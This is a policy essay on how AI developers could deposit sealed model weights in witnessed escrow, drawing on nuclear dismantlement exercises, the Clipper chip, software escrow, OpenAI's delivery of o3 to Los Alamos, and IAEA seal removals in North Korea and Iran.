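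By the end of the visit, the inspectors couldn't identify the routes by which someone might remove material, judge how well a seal would work on the container, or tell whether the host could fool the radiation detector. The visit was only meant to familiarise them with the site, so it wasn't a failed inspection, but it suggests that inspectors can learn little if they have to negotiate for basic facts on the day. A developer should let the witnesses study the room, the machines and the script well before a sealing session.

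In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain held an exercise in which they played the fictional nuclear states Tachonia and Avalonia. They negotiated which measuring and custody equipment to use, then the procedure, and finished with a visit to verify the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two countries are close allies, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that the participants' shared confidence in the process could be easily disrupted.

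Good relations carry the opposite risk. During the 2009 exercise, the hosts and inspectors became friendlier over the week. Researchers at King's College London, who helped run later exercises with students, distinguish trust, a positive expectation about another party's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that people can mistake trust for confidence. Witnesses who have spent a long and pleasant day with the developer's engineers could easily make this mistake, so their report should give the evidence for each step and not just an overall impression.

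### The four-country exercise and the reference warhead

In October 2017 about 50 people from the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden met at RAF Honington, an air base in England, for an exercise called LETTERPRESS. It was the first by the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which the four countries had formed in 2015. The casing of a WE177, an old British bomb, stood in for the "B5" bombs that a fictional state had promised to withdraw.

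The inspectors had to confirm that the declared bombs were genuine and that the state wasn't hiding others. To check for hidden bombs, they picked a storage bunker at random from those the host had declared empty and checked it for neutrons. They identified each declared bomb by a tag with reflective particles and tried a system that reads the electromagnetic fingerprint of the metal. Electronic and adhesive seals protected the monitored areas. The cameras were again notional. The hosts escorted the inspectors continuously and operated all the equipment.

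Maintaining the chain of custody took a great deal of time. Photographs of some seals left the secure area on memory cards inside tamper-indicating enclosures. The hosts controlled the transfer while the inspectors watched, and the inspectors compared the pictures by hand. The inspectors could check the electronic seals on the spot because cryptographic keys protected the data. They completed their tasks, but almost all the players said afterwards that the chain of custody was both important and frustrating. The planners had left out equipment authentication, as their predecessors had in 2009.

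LETTERPRESS also tested a stronger method of identifying a warhead. A device called TRIS records the radiation from a reference bomb as a template, which nobody sees, and then reports only whether the next bomb matches. Matching a template is much harder than passing three general checks on plutonium. But if the reference bomb is a fake, every fake that matches it will pass.

Inspectors therefore have to rely on where the reference came from. They could choose a missile at random from those on active duty and use its warhead, because a state that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defences. In LETTERPRESS, inspectors used a bomb from the active stockpile at the base, and a separate information barrier checked its plutonium. The same reasoning supports drawing a server at random from those serving paying customers. In both cases, however, the host could prepare a special group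 of missiles or servers for the draw.

Templates cause two further problems for warhead inspectors. Warheads of one type may differ slightly, so the host has to either declare the subtypes, which could reveal something about its forces, or accept a looser match, which makes cheating easier. The template also contains secret data, so both sides have to guard it for as long as the treaty lasts.

A sealing session largely avoids both problems, because copies of a weights file are identical and a hash detects any difference. A hash also reveals practically nothing about the weights, so each witness can take one home. Witnesses can also test the model by running it, whereas inspectors can't detonate a warhead to test it. The remaining difficulty, shared with warhead verification, is finding a reference that is known to be genuine.

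The Quad has since turned to monitoring between visits. DSA (2024), Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, describes an exercise with about 40 participants in a disused facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The exercise dealt with continuous monitoring as a way to make sure a state isn't secretly making or maintaining weapons.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

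An information barrier measures the secret and then hides the result, so its electronics have to be trustworthy. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all, using an idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.

The host shines neutrons through a warhead onto a grid of detectors. These are small tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they need no electronics. Let nᵢ be the number of bubbles that a genuine warhead should produce in detector i. The full set of these numbers would amount to an X-ray picture of the warhead, so the host must keep it secret. Before the test, the host privately loads each detector with N − nᵢ bubbles. If the warhead is genuine, the total afterwards is

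(N − nᵢ) + nᵢ = N

in every detector. The inspector sees a uniform grid and could have predicted it without doing the test. The random scatter gives nothing away either. If both the preloaded bubbles and the new ones vary as neutron counts naturally do, the total varies by about √N, whatever nᵢ is. For N = 10,000, that is about 100 bubbles, or 1 per cent.

A cheating host could load the detectors to suit a dummy instead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under test. If the host has prepared one set for a real warhead and the other for a dummy, the inspector will mismatch them half the time, and the grids won't be uniform. The chance of the host going undetected through ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

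The method protects the secret only if the two objects match. If the test item would produce mᵢ bubbles, the total is N + mᵢ − nᵢ, which shows the inspector how the two objects differ. An honest host that slightly misaligned a warhead could therefore reveal part of its design. A similar problem arises in a sealing session, where mismatched ciphertexts from the two rival machines could expose the weights.

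In 2016 a team from Princeton and Yale showed in the laboratory that the method could distinguish different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes without revealing the reference arrangement. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested another approach, in which a beam of gamma rays passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil whose composition the inspector doesn't know. They could tell stand-ins for genuine warheads from stand-ins for hoaxes in realistic measurement times. There is no known public test of either method on a real warhead, and both still need a reference warhead known to be genuine.

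### Role players and determined cheats

The exercises are good evidence that people can follow such procedures. Foreign inspectors worked inside sensitive or realistic sites, and in 2009 both sides were satisfied with the result. NTI, a US security organisation, reports that a larger international partnership reached a similar conclusion, finding that several countries could verify dismantling together but that it would be challenging. The exercises also exposed faults that planners had missed, such as paint that wouldn't hold a seal and a shortage of escorts.

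The exercises also showed how much work verification takes. The Quad needed about 50 people, including planners, to simulate one inspection at one site. A dismantling exercise in Germany in 2022 took its organisers and participants thousands of hours. A sealing session has fewer rooms and no explosives, but the developer should still provide separate staff to escort the witnesses and to run the machines, unlike in the 2009 exercise, where the same people tried to do both.

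The exercises provide very little evidence about a state determined to cheat, because the players wanted the procedure to work and no government stood to gain a hidden bomb. After the 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom identified several moments when the host could have diverted material or staged a deception. They doubted that a real host would take the risk, because it couldn't have predicted these openings. But a host that had spent years rehearsing might create its own. Equipment authentication was also left out, so the exercises didn't test one of the most promising ways to cheat.

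Real treaties provide limited evidence about cheating. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them. Weaker earlier systems repeatedly failed to find undeclared nuclear facilities.

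Before a real sealing, the parties could stage rehearsals in which a hired team sometimes tries to substitute a decoy, without telling the witnesses when. If the witnesses caught 20 out of 20 independent attempts, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that the witnesses would miss fewer than about 14 per cent of similar attempts. This estimate would apply only to tricks the hired team had thought of.

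## Earlier cases of witnessed escrow and escorted AI weights

The warhead exercises used stand-in bombs and role players. In a few other cases, organisations deposited or delivered things they really needed to protect, including the keys to encrypted telephones, the source code of commercial software and, in 2025, the weights of an OpenAI model. Only the last case involved AI weights, and they were delivered to a customer, not put into escrow.

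### The Clipper chip's split keys

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with a lawful wiretap decrypt them. Every chip had its own secret 80-bit key U. The government split each key into two parts, with U = U₁ ⊕ U₂, so that either part alone revealed nothing. It gave one part to each of two escrow agents. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the agents as NIST and a division of the Treasury. Each was to release its part only to an agency that certified it was conducting an authorised wiretap.

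*The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993) describes the original plan. An agent from each organisation would enter a vault at Mykotronx, the company that programmed the chips, and type a secret number into a laptop. The laptop would compute the keys for about 300 chips from the two secret numbers and the chips' serial numbers. Each agent would leave with a floppy disk of key parts, and someone might then destroy the laptop. Anyone who learned both secret numbers could have recomputed every key from that session.

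The procedure in use by 1994 added more randomness and many more precautions. According to Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, it worked as follows:

1. Each agency generated a random seed and a "key number" on its own computer. Its officers carried them to the vault on floppy disks in numbered, tamper-detecting packages.
2. At least one officer from each agency stayed in the vault throughout. If one had to step out, everyone left, and it took both officers to unlock the door again.
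3. A workstation combined the seeds with random typing by the officers and generated the keys. A technician from neither agency programmed the chips, at up to about 120 an hour.
4. The workstation split each key, encrypted both parts under a key made from the two key numbers, and wrote four copies of each agency's parts to floppy disks.
5. The officers ran a program to erase the keys, locked the workstation's hard disks in a safe and wrote up their logs. Each agency sent two officers, and each officer took two copies home.
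6. Back at the agency, the officers inspected each other's packages and put the copies in two safes, each of which needed two people to open.

Because of step 4, an agency couldn't read its own key parts without the other agency's key number. A thief who emptied one agency's safes would have had encrypted parts and only half of what was needed to decrypt them. But losing either agency's records would have made the deposit useless, which is why there were so many copies. The three-of-five key shares described earlier don't have this weakness.

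The officers had a good record of who entered the vault and who carried each disk, but they couldn't see what the workstation was doing. Denning and Smid mention no test in which the officers rebuilt a key from the disks and tried it on a finished chip. Without such a test, a software fault could have filled the safes with useless numbers. Investigators might not have noticed for a long time, because by June 1994 the agents had released no key parts for a real wiretap. No later release is publicly known.

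Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning was an outside reviewer who supported it, so neither was a neutral observer. Their article describes the safeguards but expressly does not assess how well they worked. Denning (1994) told Congress in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* that the risk of unauthorised access would be acceptably low and that audits would detect any misuse.

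The choice of witnesses was a more basic problem. Both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which wanted the keys. The telephone users who could be wiretapped had no representative in the vault. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that nearly all the comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals opposed the plan, and that some argued the government couldn't act as an independent escrow agent. A developer would have the same complaint about a weights escrow in which the beneficiaries held every key share.

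### Why Clipper failed

The best-known technical flaw was in how the chips validated calls, not in the safes. At the start of a call, each chip sent a data field containing the call's key, encrypted under the chip's own key U, so that investigators could later recover it. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if this field passed a validity check. But it lacked the sending chip's U, so it could test only a 16-bit check value, not whether the field contained the call's key.

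In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 (2^16) attempts. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but investigators who obtained both key parts would recover only junk. Denning and Smid estimated that this would take about 42 minutes, too slow for a telephone call but not for email. They expected later devices to lock up after too many failed attempts.

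The receiving chip was in much the same position as a beneficiary with a sealed model. A sealing session avoids this particular weakness because its key-commitment value has 256 bits instead of 16.

Clipper also sold badly. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that AT&T had planned to sell a telephone encryption device without escrow, until the government persuaded it to use Clipper and promised to buy a large number. The Clipper version cost over $1,000. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in the series by early 1996. But some models had no Clipper chip, and the Clipper-only model went mainly to the US government. Most of the government's devices sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper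 Chip)*.

NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if all 15,000 telephones had contained a Clipper chip, the running costs would have exceeded $1,000 per telephone per year. Only part of the cost would have been for the telephones, because the same agents held keys for the government's data-encryption cards.

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign customers was most likely the decisive factor. Software companies argued that nobody abroad would buy encryption if the US government held the keys. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. One interviewee, Richard George of the National Security Agency, instead gave most weight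 to court rulings against the encryption rules and public anger about privacy.

None of these explanations involves a theft from the escrow agents. But this is little reason to think the safes were secure, because the programme stayed small and there is no public evidence that anyone tried to rob them. Blaze thinks a growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target.

The foreign customers' objection also applies to sealed weights. A European beneficiary that feared another order like that of June 2026 would be unlikely to accept a deposit whose key shares were all in US agencies. It would also need a say in whether anyone could destroy the shares. Denning told Congress that if Clipper's escrow proved unsafe, the government could destroy the keys and leave users with strong encryption. If the holders of a sealed model's key shares destroyed them, the beneficiary could never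 decrypt the weights.

### Software escrow and the witnessed build

Commercial software escrow is much more common. An agent holds a program's source code for the customers, whose engineers would struggle to repair or update the program with only the compiled version. The agent may release the source code if the developer goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The National Research Council describes an escrow agent as a disinterested party that is legally bound to follow the agreed rules and liable for mistakes.

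Unlike a witness at a sealing session, the agent can usually read the deposit. But a disk full of source code may still be incomplete, out of date or from the wrong product. Agents therefore sell several levels of testing. The names vary between firms, but the levels are broadly these:

| Test | What the agent does | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| File check | Opens the deposit, scans it for viruses and lists the files | The files are readable | They may belong to another product |
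| Inventory | Looks for the code, tools and instructions that a programmer would need | Nothing obvious is missing | The code may not compile |
| Build | Compiles the code, or watches the developer do it | The code produces a program | It may be an old version |
| Comparison | Compares the new program with the one the customer uses | The deposit matches the product | The program may need other systems that are not in the deposit |
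| Use test | Installs the new program and tries its functions | The program works on current equipment | The developer may not deposit later updates |

The build test is much stronger if the agent compiles the program instead of watching the developer's engineers do it. Suppose the program needs a small library that the engineers installed on their computers years ago and forgot to deposit. The build will succeed on those computers, so an agent that only watches will report a pass. But the build will fail if the agent starts with an empty computer and uses only the deposit. The agent will also discover any step that the engineers know by heart but left out of the instructions.

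A watched build is still useful because the agent can record the commands, the tool versions and the hashes of the results. It also suits developers who won't let their code leave the building before a release. But it depends on the developer's computers and knowledge, and the customer may have neither if the developer goes bankrupt.

Escrow agents often say that most deposits fail at first. Iron Mountain, for many years a large US agent, advertised that about three-quarters of the deposits it had tested needed more input from the developer before they would compile. Iron Mountain was selling the tests, and customers may have been more likely to order one for a deposit they already doubted, so the figure isn't a reliable failure rate for deposits in general. No known independent study measures how often released deposits work.

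A more basic failure is having no working escrow programme at all, as was the case when the domain-name registrar RegisterFly was collapsing in 2007. ICANN's standard contract provided for registrars to deposit their customer records in escrow, but ICANN had not yet put a programme into operation. It had to ask a US federal court to make RegisterFly hand over the records. ICANN started a working escrow programme later that year.

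### Microsoft's code in Switzerland

Microsoft's European commitments of April 2025 address almost the same fear as a weights escrow. European governments worried that Washington could order American companies to cut off their cloud services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would fight any such order in court. In case it lost, Microsoft would store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use the code to keep services running.

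Microsoft is therefore the depositor, and the beneficiaries are its European partners and, through them, their customers. In the announcement, Microsoft did not name an independent escrow agent, provide for witnesses or set out a test. It has since expanded its range of "sovereign" cloud products for Europe, including some that European companies operate. But there is no known public account of an outsider inspecting the Swiss repository, listing its contents or building a working service from it, so on public evidence the deposit has not passed even the file check in the table.

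Microsoft may have shown its partners more in private. It also has a commercial reason to keep the promise, because European governments are large customers. But a court order that forced it to suspend services might also forbid it to release the code. Keeping the repository in Switzerland would help only if someone outside Microsoft's control could open it.

Besides the code, a partner would also need data centres, trained staff, the customers' data and the secret keys Microsoft uses to sign its updates. The most convincing test would be for a partner's engineers to build a small version of the service from the repository once a year, without Microsoft's help, and run it for a week.

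### The delivery to Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains US nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that researchers at three national laboratories would share the model.

In May, OpenAI staff brought the weights of the model, o3, to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Joshua Keating, who wrote the article, visited the laboratory the following January, so the description presumably comes from people there. Vox discloses that its parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

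Official statements confirm the installation but not the delivery by briefcase. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. NNSA (2025), the government agency that oversees the laboratory, published nearly the same text but mentioned only OpenAI's "o-series" models. Neither explained how the weights had arrived. No public information shows whether OpenAI encrypted the drives, who held the key, whether the briefcases had tamper-indicating seals or whether anyone compared hashes on arrival.

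OpenAI was sending weights to a trusted customer, with none of the conditions of an escrow. The guards protected OpenAI against theft in transit but did nothing to prove to the laboratory that the briefcases held o3. The laboratory had little reason to doubt it, because OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by sending its own government a decoy.

The laboratory also didn't need to rely on trust for long, because it could run the model. Researchers started using it for a wide range of scientific work, and Gary Grider, who directs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised how fast people came to depend on it. Random noise would have failed immediately, and a much weaker model would probably have disappointed people who already used OpenAI's products elsewhere, although nobody has reported a formal comparison with the public o3.

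Venado is not connected to the internet, so the laboratory could also, in principle, keep using its installed copy of o3 if OpenAI switched off its public service. This continued access is the main advantage a beneficiary wants from an escrow. But the laboratory gets a newer model only if OpenAI delivers one, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since May 2025.

The Los Alamos case is therefore good evidence that a developer can move a leading model's weights out of its own data centres and run them on someone else's computer, but poor evidence that a developer would do this for a foreign government.

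### Running the deposit as a test

The laboratory had better evidence about its model than Clipper's escrow officers had about their keys, because it used the weights and found out whether they worked. The officers had a far more detailed custody record and knew who had carried every disk, but they did not know whether the numbers on the disks would decrypt a call. Similarly, a software escrow agent learns more by building the program on an empty computer than by watching the developer build it, and learns least by only storing the disk.

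Beneficiaries of a sealed model could use this idea without taking the model away. The tests in the sealing session described earlier end with a trial decryption and a hash comparison, which show that the file is unchanged but not that the beneficiaries could run it. After the trial decryption, their engineers could install the decrypted weights on an isolated computer inside the guarded enclosure, following only the deposited instructions, and ask the model new questions. The developer's staff would watch but not help. If the engineers got stuck, the developer would add the missing software or instructions to the deposit, and the engineers would start again.

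This test is demanding for the developer because a frontier model needs a large, expensive computer, and the beneficiaries' engineers would be working next to the plaintext for days. The developer could reduce the risk of theft by supplying the computer and destroying its storage afterwards, but then the beneficiaries would again be relying on a machine they didn't choose, and its chips might differ from their own. A test on the developer's computer would still expose missing files and bad instructions, which are probably the most common honest mistakes.

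A cheaper test would be to open old deposits. If the developer seals a new model every year, the agreement could let the beneficiaries open each deposit after three years, when the model is less valuable. They would have to collect the real key shares, decrypt the real file and run it on their own hardware. None of the earlier cases included a regular test of this kind. If the developer had sealed decoys from the beginning, the first opening would reveal it in the fourth year. Each successful opening would give the beneficiaries more reason to trust the deposits still sealed.

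That trust would have limits, because a developer could seal three genuine models to build a reputation and then, under pressure from its government, seal a decoy as the fourth. The beneficiaries would not find out for another three years, unless they needed the model sooner. Some developers would refuse to release even an old model, because anyone with the weights could remove its safeguards. They could let the beneficiaries open and run the old deposit in a guarded room and then delete the plaintext. This would still test the shares, the ciphertext and the instructions.

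## What happened when seals were removed or monitoring stopped

The IAEA's seals and cameras can't stop a state from removing them. North Korea removed them in December 2002. Iran has removed seals or cameras several times since 2004, and since June 2025 it has kept inspectors away from the uranium that most worries the agency. In both countries, the agency quickly learned that it had lost its monitoring, but it hasn't been able to regain its knowledge of the material.

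### North Korea in December 2002

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there continuously to monitor the freeze. In October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to take away its seals and cameras, or it would act alone. The agency proposed talks instead. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what happened next:

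- 21 December: North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the main reactor and disrupted the cameras. They also removed the equipment guarding 20 damaged fuel rods.
- 22 December: They cut all the seals at the pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium.
- 23 December: They cut seals at the plant that made new fuel rods.
- 23 and 24 December: They removed seals and disrupted cameras at the reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel.
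- 27 December: North Korea told the agency that its inspectors should leave. The last two were due to go on 31 December.

The IAEA noticed immediately because its inspectors were on site and, by its account, watched North Korean staff remove the seals, cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. Responsibility was clear because North Korea had announced its intention in writing nine days before cutting the first seal. The inspectors took home the broken seals and the recordings from 15 cameras.

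Those recordings covered the period up to the removal, after which the IAEA could no longer verify that the plutonium was still in peaceful use. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day (IAEA, 2022). It later announced that it had reprocessed fuel in 2003, 2005 and 2009 (Nuclear Engineering International). Euronews (2026) reports that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has barred inspectors since 2009. In April 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi cited an estimate that North Korea has a few dozen warheads.

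The seals gave a prompt and unmistakable warning, but nobody was able to use it to stop North Korea. They also covered only part of what the agency wanted to verify. No seal covered the reported enrichment programme, and the agency had never been able to confirm that North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material, in 1992, was complete.

### Iran since January 2006

On 10 January 2006, Iran openly broke seals on uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. On 4 February, the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council. Weichselbraun's *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, an anthropological study of the agency's seals, concludes that this removal did not seriously hamper the inspectors' monitoring.

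Later losses of monitoring in Iran were more damaging. A 2015 agreement with world powers had given the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extra access, but Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in February 2021. It let some cameras keep running but withheld the recordings. According to Crisis Group, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned the agency's board that the IAEA was becoming less confident it could maintain continuity of knowledge. In June 2022, after the board criticised Iran, Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras.

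The agency again knew at once what had happened and who had ordered it. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at Iran's declared enrichment plants, but they had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making because they no longer had access to the workshops. In November 2024 the IAEA (2024) told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge because of Iran's decision in 2021.

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped work when the attacks began, and the agency withdrew them by the end of the month for their safety. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June. This included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors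 had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material.

In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited none of the bombed facilities and all of the undamaged ones except one still under construction, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency also saw activity at other bombed sites, but couldn't confirm what it was for without going there.

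New US and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 halted inspections again. Inspectors returned in June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency can't provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

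Governments disagree about who is to blame for the length of the gap in inspections, although it is clear who bombed the sites and who has refused access since. On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran blames the attacks and the threat of more, and says it has no guarantee that the United States won't use what inspectors learn to attack again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

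### Rebuilding continuity of knowledge

When a single seal fails, inspectors can sometimes put things right with one trip. If the agency's technicians can't verify a seal from a large store of nuclear material, an inspector arranges an urgent return visit and recounts everything that was behind it, according to Weichselbraun. After a long gap at several sites, the process would go roughly like this:

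1. The state declares what material it has now, where it is and in what form. Iran still owes the agency such a report on the bombed sites.
2. The state and the agency agree on how inspectors can reach the material safely.
3. Inspectors count the containers, weigh them and measure their contents.
4. They compare the results with the last stock they knew about, and the state explains any difference.
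5. They attach new seals and restart the cameras.

A new measurement restores continuity from that day forward. The agency can draw conclusions about the gap in monitoring only if the old and new figures agree, or if it can check the state's explanation of the difference.

Suppose inspectors eventually find 400 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of most highly enriched uranium. The missing 40.9 kg might be under rubble, dispersed by a bomb, in another tunnel or inside a secret enrichment plant. Iran could offer an innocent explanation that inspectors might be unable to test. If they found all 440.9 kg, they could be fairly sure that none of the old stock had gone elsewhere. Even then, a measurement error of 1 per cent would leave about 4 kg in doubt, and Iran might have enriched more uranium at a plant they hadn't seen.

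Centrifuges are harder to account for than the old uranium. Inspectors don't know how many Iran has built since February 2021, so counting the ones it shows them can't reveal whether others exist. They would have to rely on Iran's own production records and check those against any other evidence they find, such as purchases of materials.

In North Korea, some of the evidence is probably lost. In 2002, the agency wanted to restore continuity by reinstalling its seals and cameras and measuring the nuclear material. But reprocessing dissolves the fuel rods, and inspectors cannot measure plutonium that was used up in a nuclear test. If they return, they will have to reconstruct more than two decades of production from waste, the remaining plutonium and North Korea's own records.

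Delay makes this harder. The agency aims to detect the diversion of about one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it has now gone 17 months without a check in Iran. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) already predicted that re-establishing a full picture would be long and difficult. The gap also makes the political dispute harder to settle. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that without inspectors, governments have to rely on their own intelligence and have no agreed facts to negotiate from.

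### Accident, protest or concealment

Weichselbraun, who did her fieldwork as an intern in the agency's training section, found that its staff recognize many conditions between an intact seal and a broken one, although a seal is supposed to be one or the other. Technicians in Vienna use a list of codes to grade problems. A seal with a badly tied knot may still pass, but one with a slip knot fails because someone could have opened it without leaving evidence, even though the inspector made the mistake. Workers at the plant may also have accidentally damaged a seal with equipment.

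When a seal fails, one inspector told her, "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story". Inspectors check how much material the seal protected, look at camera footage and ask the plant's operators what happened. They may find an innocent explanation, but someone stealing material would have good reason to make the damage look like an accident.

When a state openly removes a seal, others still have to interpret why it did so. Iran openly removed seals three times between 2004 and 2006. In the summer of 2004, it removed seals from centrifuges under development, and the agency reported that its monitoring there could no longer be considered effective. The removal drew little public reaction. In August 2005, Iran removed seals from a uranium conversion plant in Isfahan. Inspectors could still monitor the plant, but the board held an emergency meeting and in September found Iran in breach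 of its safeguards agreement.

Weichselbraun attributes the difference to an agreement of November 2004, in which Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend this work during negotiations. After that, breaking a seal also broke a diplomatic promise. This is plausible, but Iran also had a new conservative president by then and was restarting uranium conversion rather than testing centrifuges. Whatever the explanation, the political reaction was a poor measure of how much knowledge the inspectors had lost.

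Iran presented the 2005 removal as a response to its negotiating partners' broken promises, while many Western diplomats and newspapers saw it as defiance. The cut seals were consistent with both views. Cankaya makes a similar point about monitoring data centres, where a technical mismatch does not show whether anyone intended it. If two hashes differ, the cause could be a faulty drive, a careless operator or fraud.

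### What two famous failures leave out

The North Korean and Iranian cases are well known because monitoring failed, so we can't tell from them how often custody breaks down among the tens of thousands of seals the IAEA checks each year. One inspector told Weichselbraun that inspection results were satisfactory 99.9 per cent of the time, but this was a personal impression, not an official statistic.

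The cases may also make breaks look easier to notice than they are, because in each one a government acted openly or bombs fell on the site. These governments also don't closely resemble an AI developer, which would normally have to obey a court and could lose customers. The cases are more relevant to a developer whose own government has ordered it to stop cooperating.

### Repairing a broken chain for AI weights

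No known deposit of AI weights has had a break in custody, so the rules suggested here are all inferred from the nuclear cases and the design of the sealing session.

As long as the developer cooperates, the parties can fix most breaks in the chain of custody by repeating the session. If the witnesses return on the second morning and find a torn seal on the encrypting machine, they can bring in another machine and start again without finding out whether the seal was torn by accident or on purpose. If the problem is discovered a month later, the developer can bring back the same input file, and the witnesses can check it against the signed list of hashes. They need to test the model again only if the break cast doubt on the original file or the machine that hashed it. The main drawback is that repeating the session exposes the weights to theft again.

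If relations have already failed, the developer won't bring the file back. The table shows what the beneficiaries could still do on their own, assuming five key shares with a threshold of three.

| What is in doubt | How the beneficiaries can check | What they can repair |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the ciphertext | Compare its hash with the signed list | Replace it with a good copy |
| One or two key shares lost | Ask each holder | Use the other three to make new shares |
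| One or two key shares copied | Often impossible | Renew all the shares |
| Three key shares lost | Ask each holder | Nothing |
| The encrypting machine | Open the deposit | Nothing |
| The input file | Open the deposit and run the model | Nothing |

Opening the deposit is the equivalent of measuring the uranium again. If the developer has withdrawn its service, the release conditions may allow the beneficiaries to open it, and finding a working model would end most of their doubts. But if the deposit is a decoy, they will have discovered the problem when they can no longer fix it.

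They may also have very little time to ask for a repeat. The inspectors in North Korea had 19 days between the first letter and their scheduled departure, and in June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off its foreign users as soon as the US order arrived. The parties should therefore do their most thorough checks early. The beneficiaries and share holders could finish their hash checks within a month of the session, while the developer keeps the input file ready for a repeat. The beneficiaries could withhold part of the payment until these checks are complete.

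The agreement also needs a rule for breaks that are discovered later. One option is to void the deposit after any unexplained break. The operator of the internet's root key does much the same with a new key after a lapse in custody, but it can easily make another. Automatic voiding would be dangerous for an escrow's beneficiaries, because a developer under pressure from its government could escape its promise by tearing a seal. The holders would also have to destroy their shares to protect the developer, and the beneficiaries would then have nothing until the developer sealed a replacement.

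It would be safer to require a repeat deposit within a fixed period, say 30 days, and keep the old deposit valid until the new one passes its checks. If someone may have copied a share, the holders could renew the shares in the meantime. The party that had custody at the time of the break would pay for the repeat, whatever the cause. Nobody would then have to argue about intent, which the IAEA's board couldn't settle even when Iran had announced what it was doing.

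The agreement should also state that these duties continue if a wider deal collapses. North Korea argued that the freeze came from its agreement with the United States and did not concern the IAEA. The agency replied that a separate treaty obligation required some of the same seals. A developer could similarly argue that its custody duties ended with its commercial contract.

The sealing can't be repeated if the developer refuses to take part, so a cautious beneficiary would want a second deposit from the start. This would need its own session, machines, key and holders, preferably in another country. Another copy of the first ciphertext would not be enough, because it would depend on the same key. If each deposit had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, both would fail 1 per cent of the time. The risks would not be fully independent, though, because a developer that supplied a decoy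 once could supply it twice. A second deposit would also add to the risk of theft, and the developer would probably ask for something in return.
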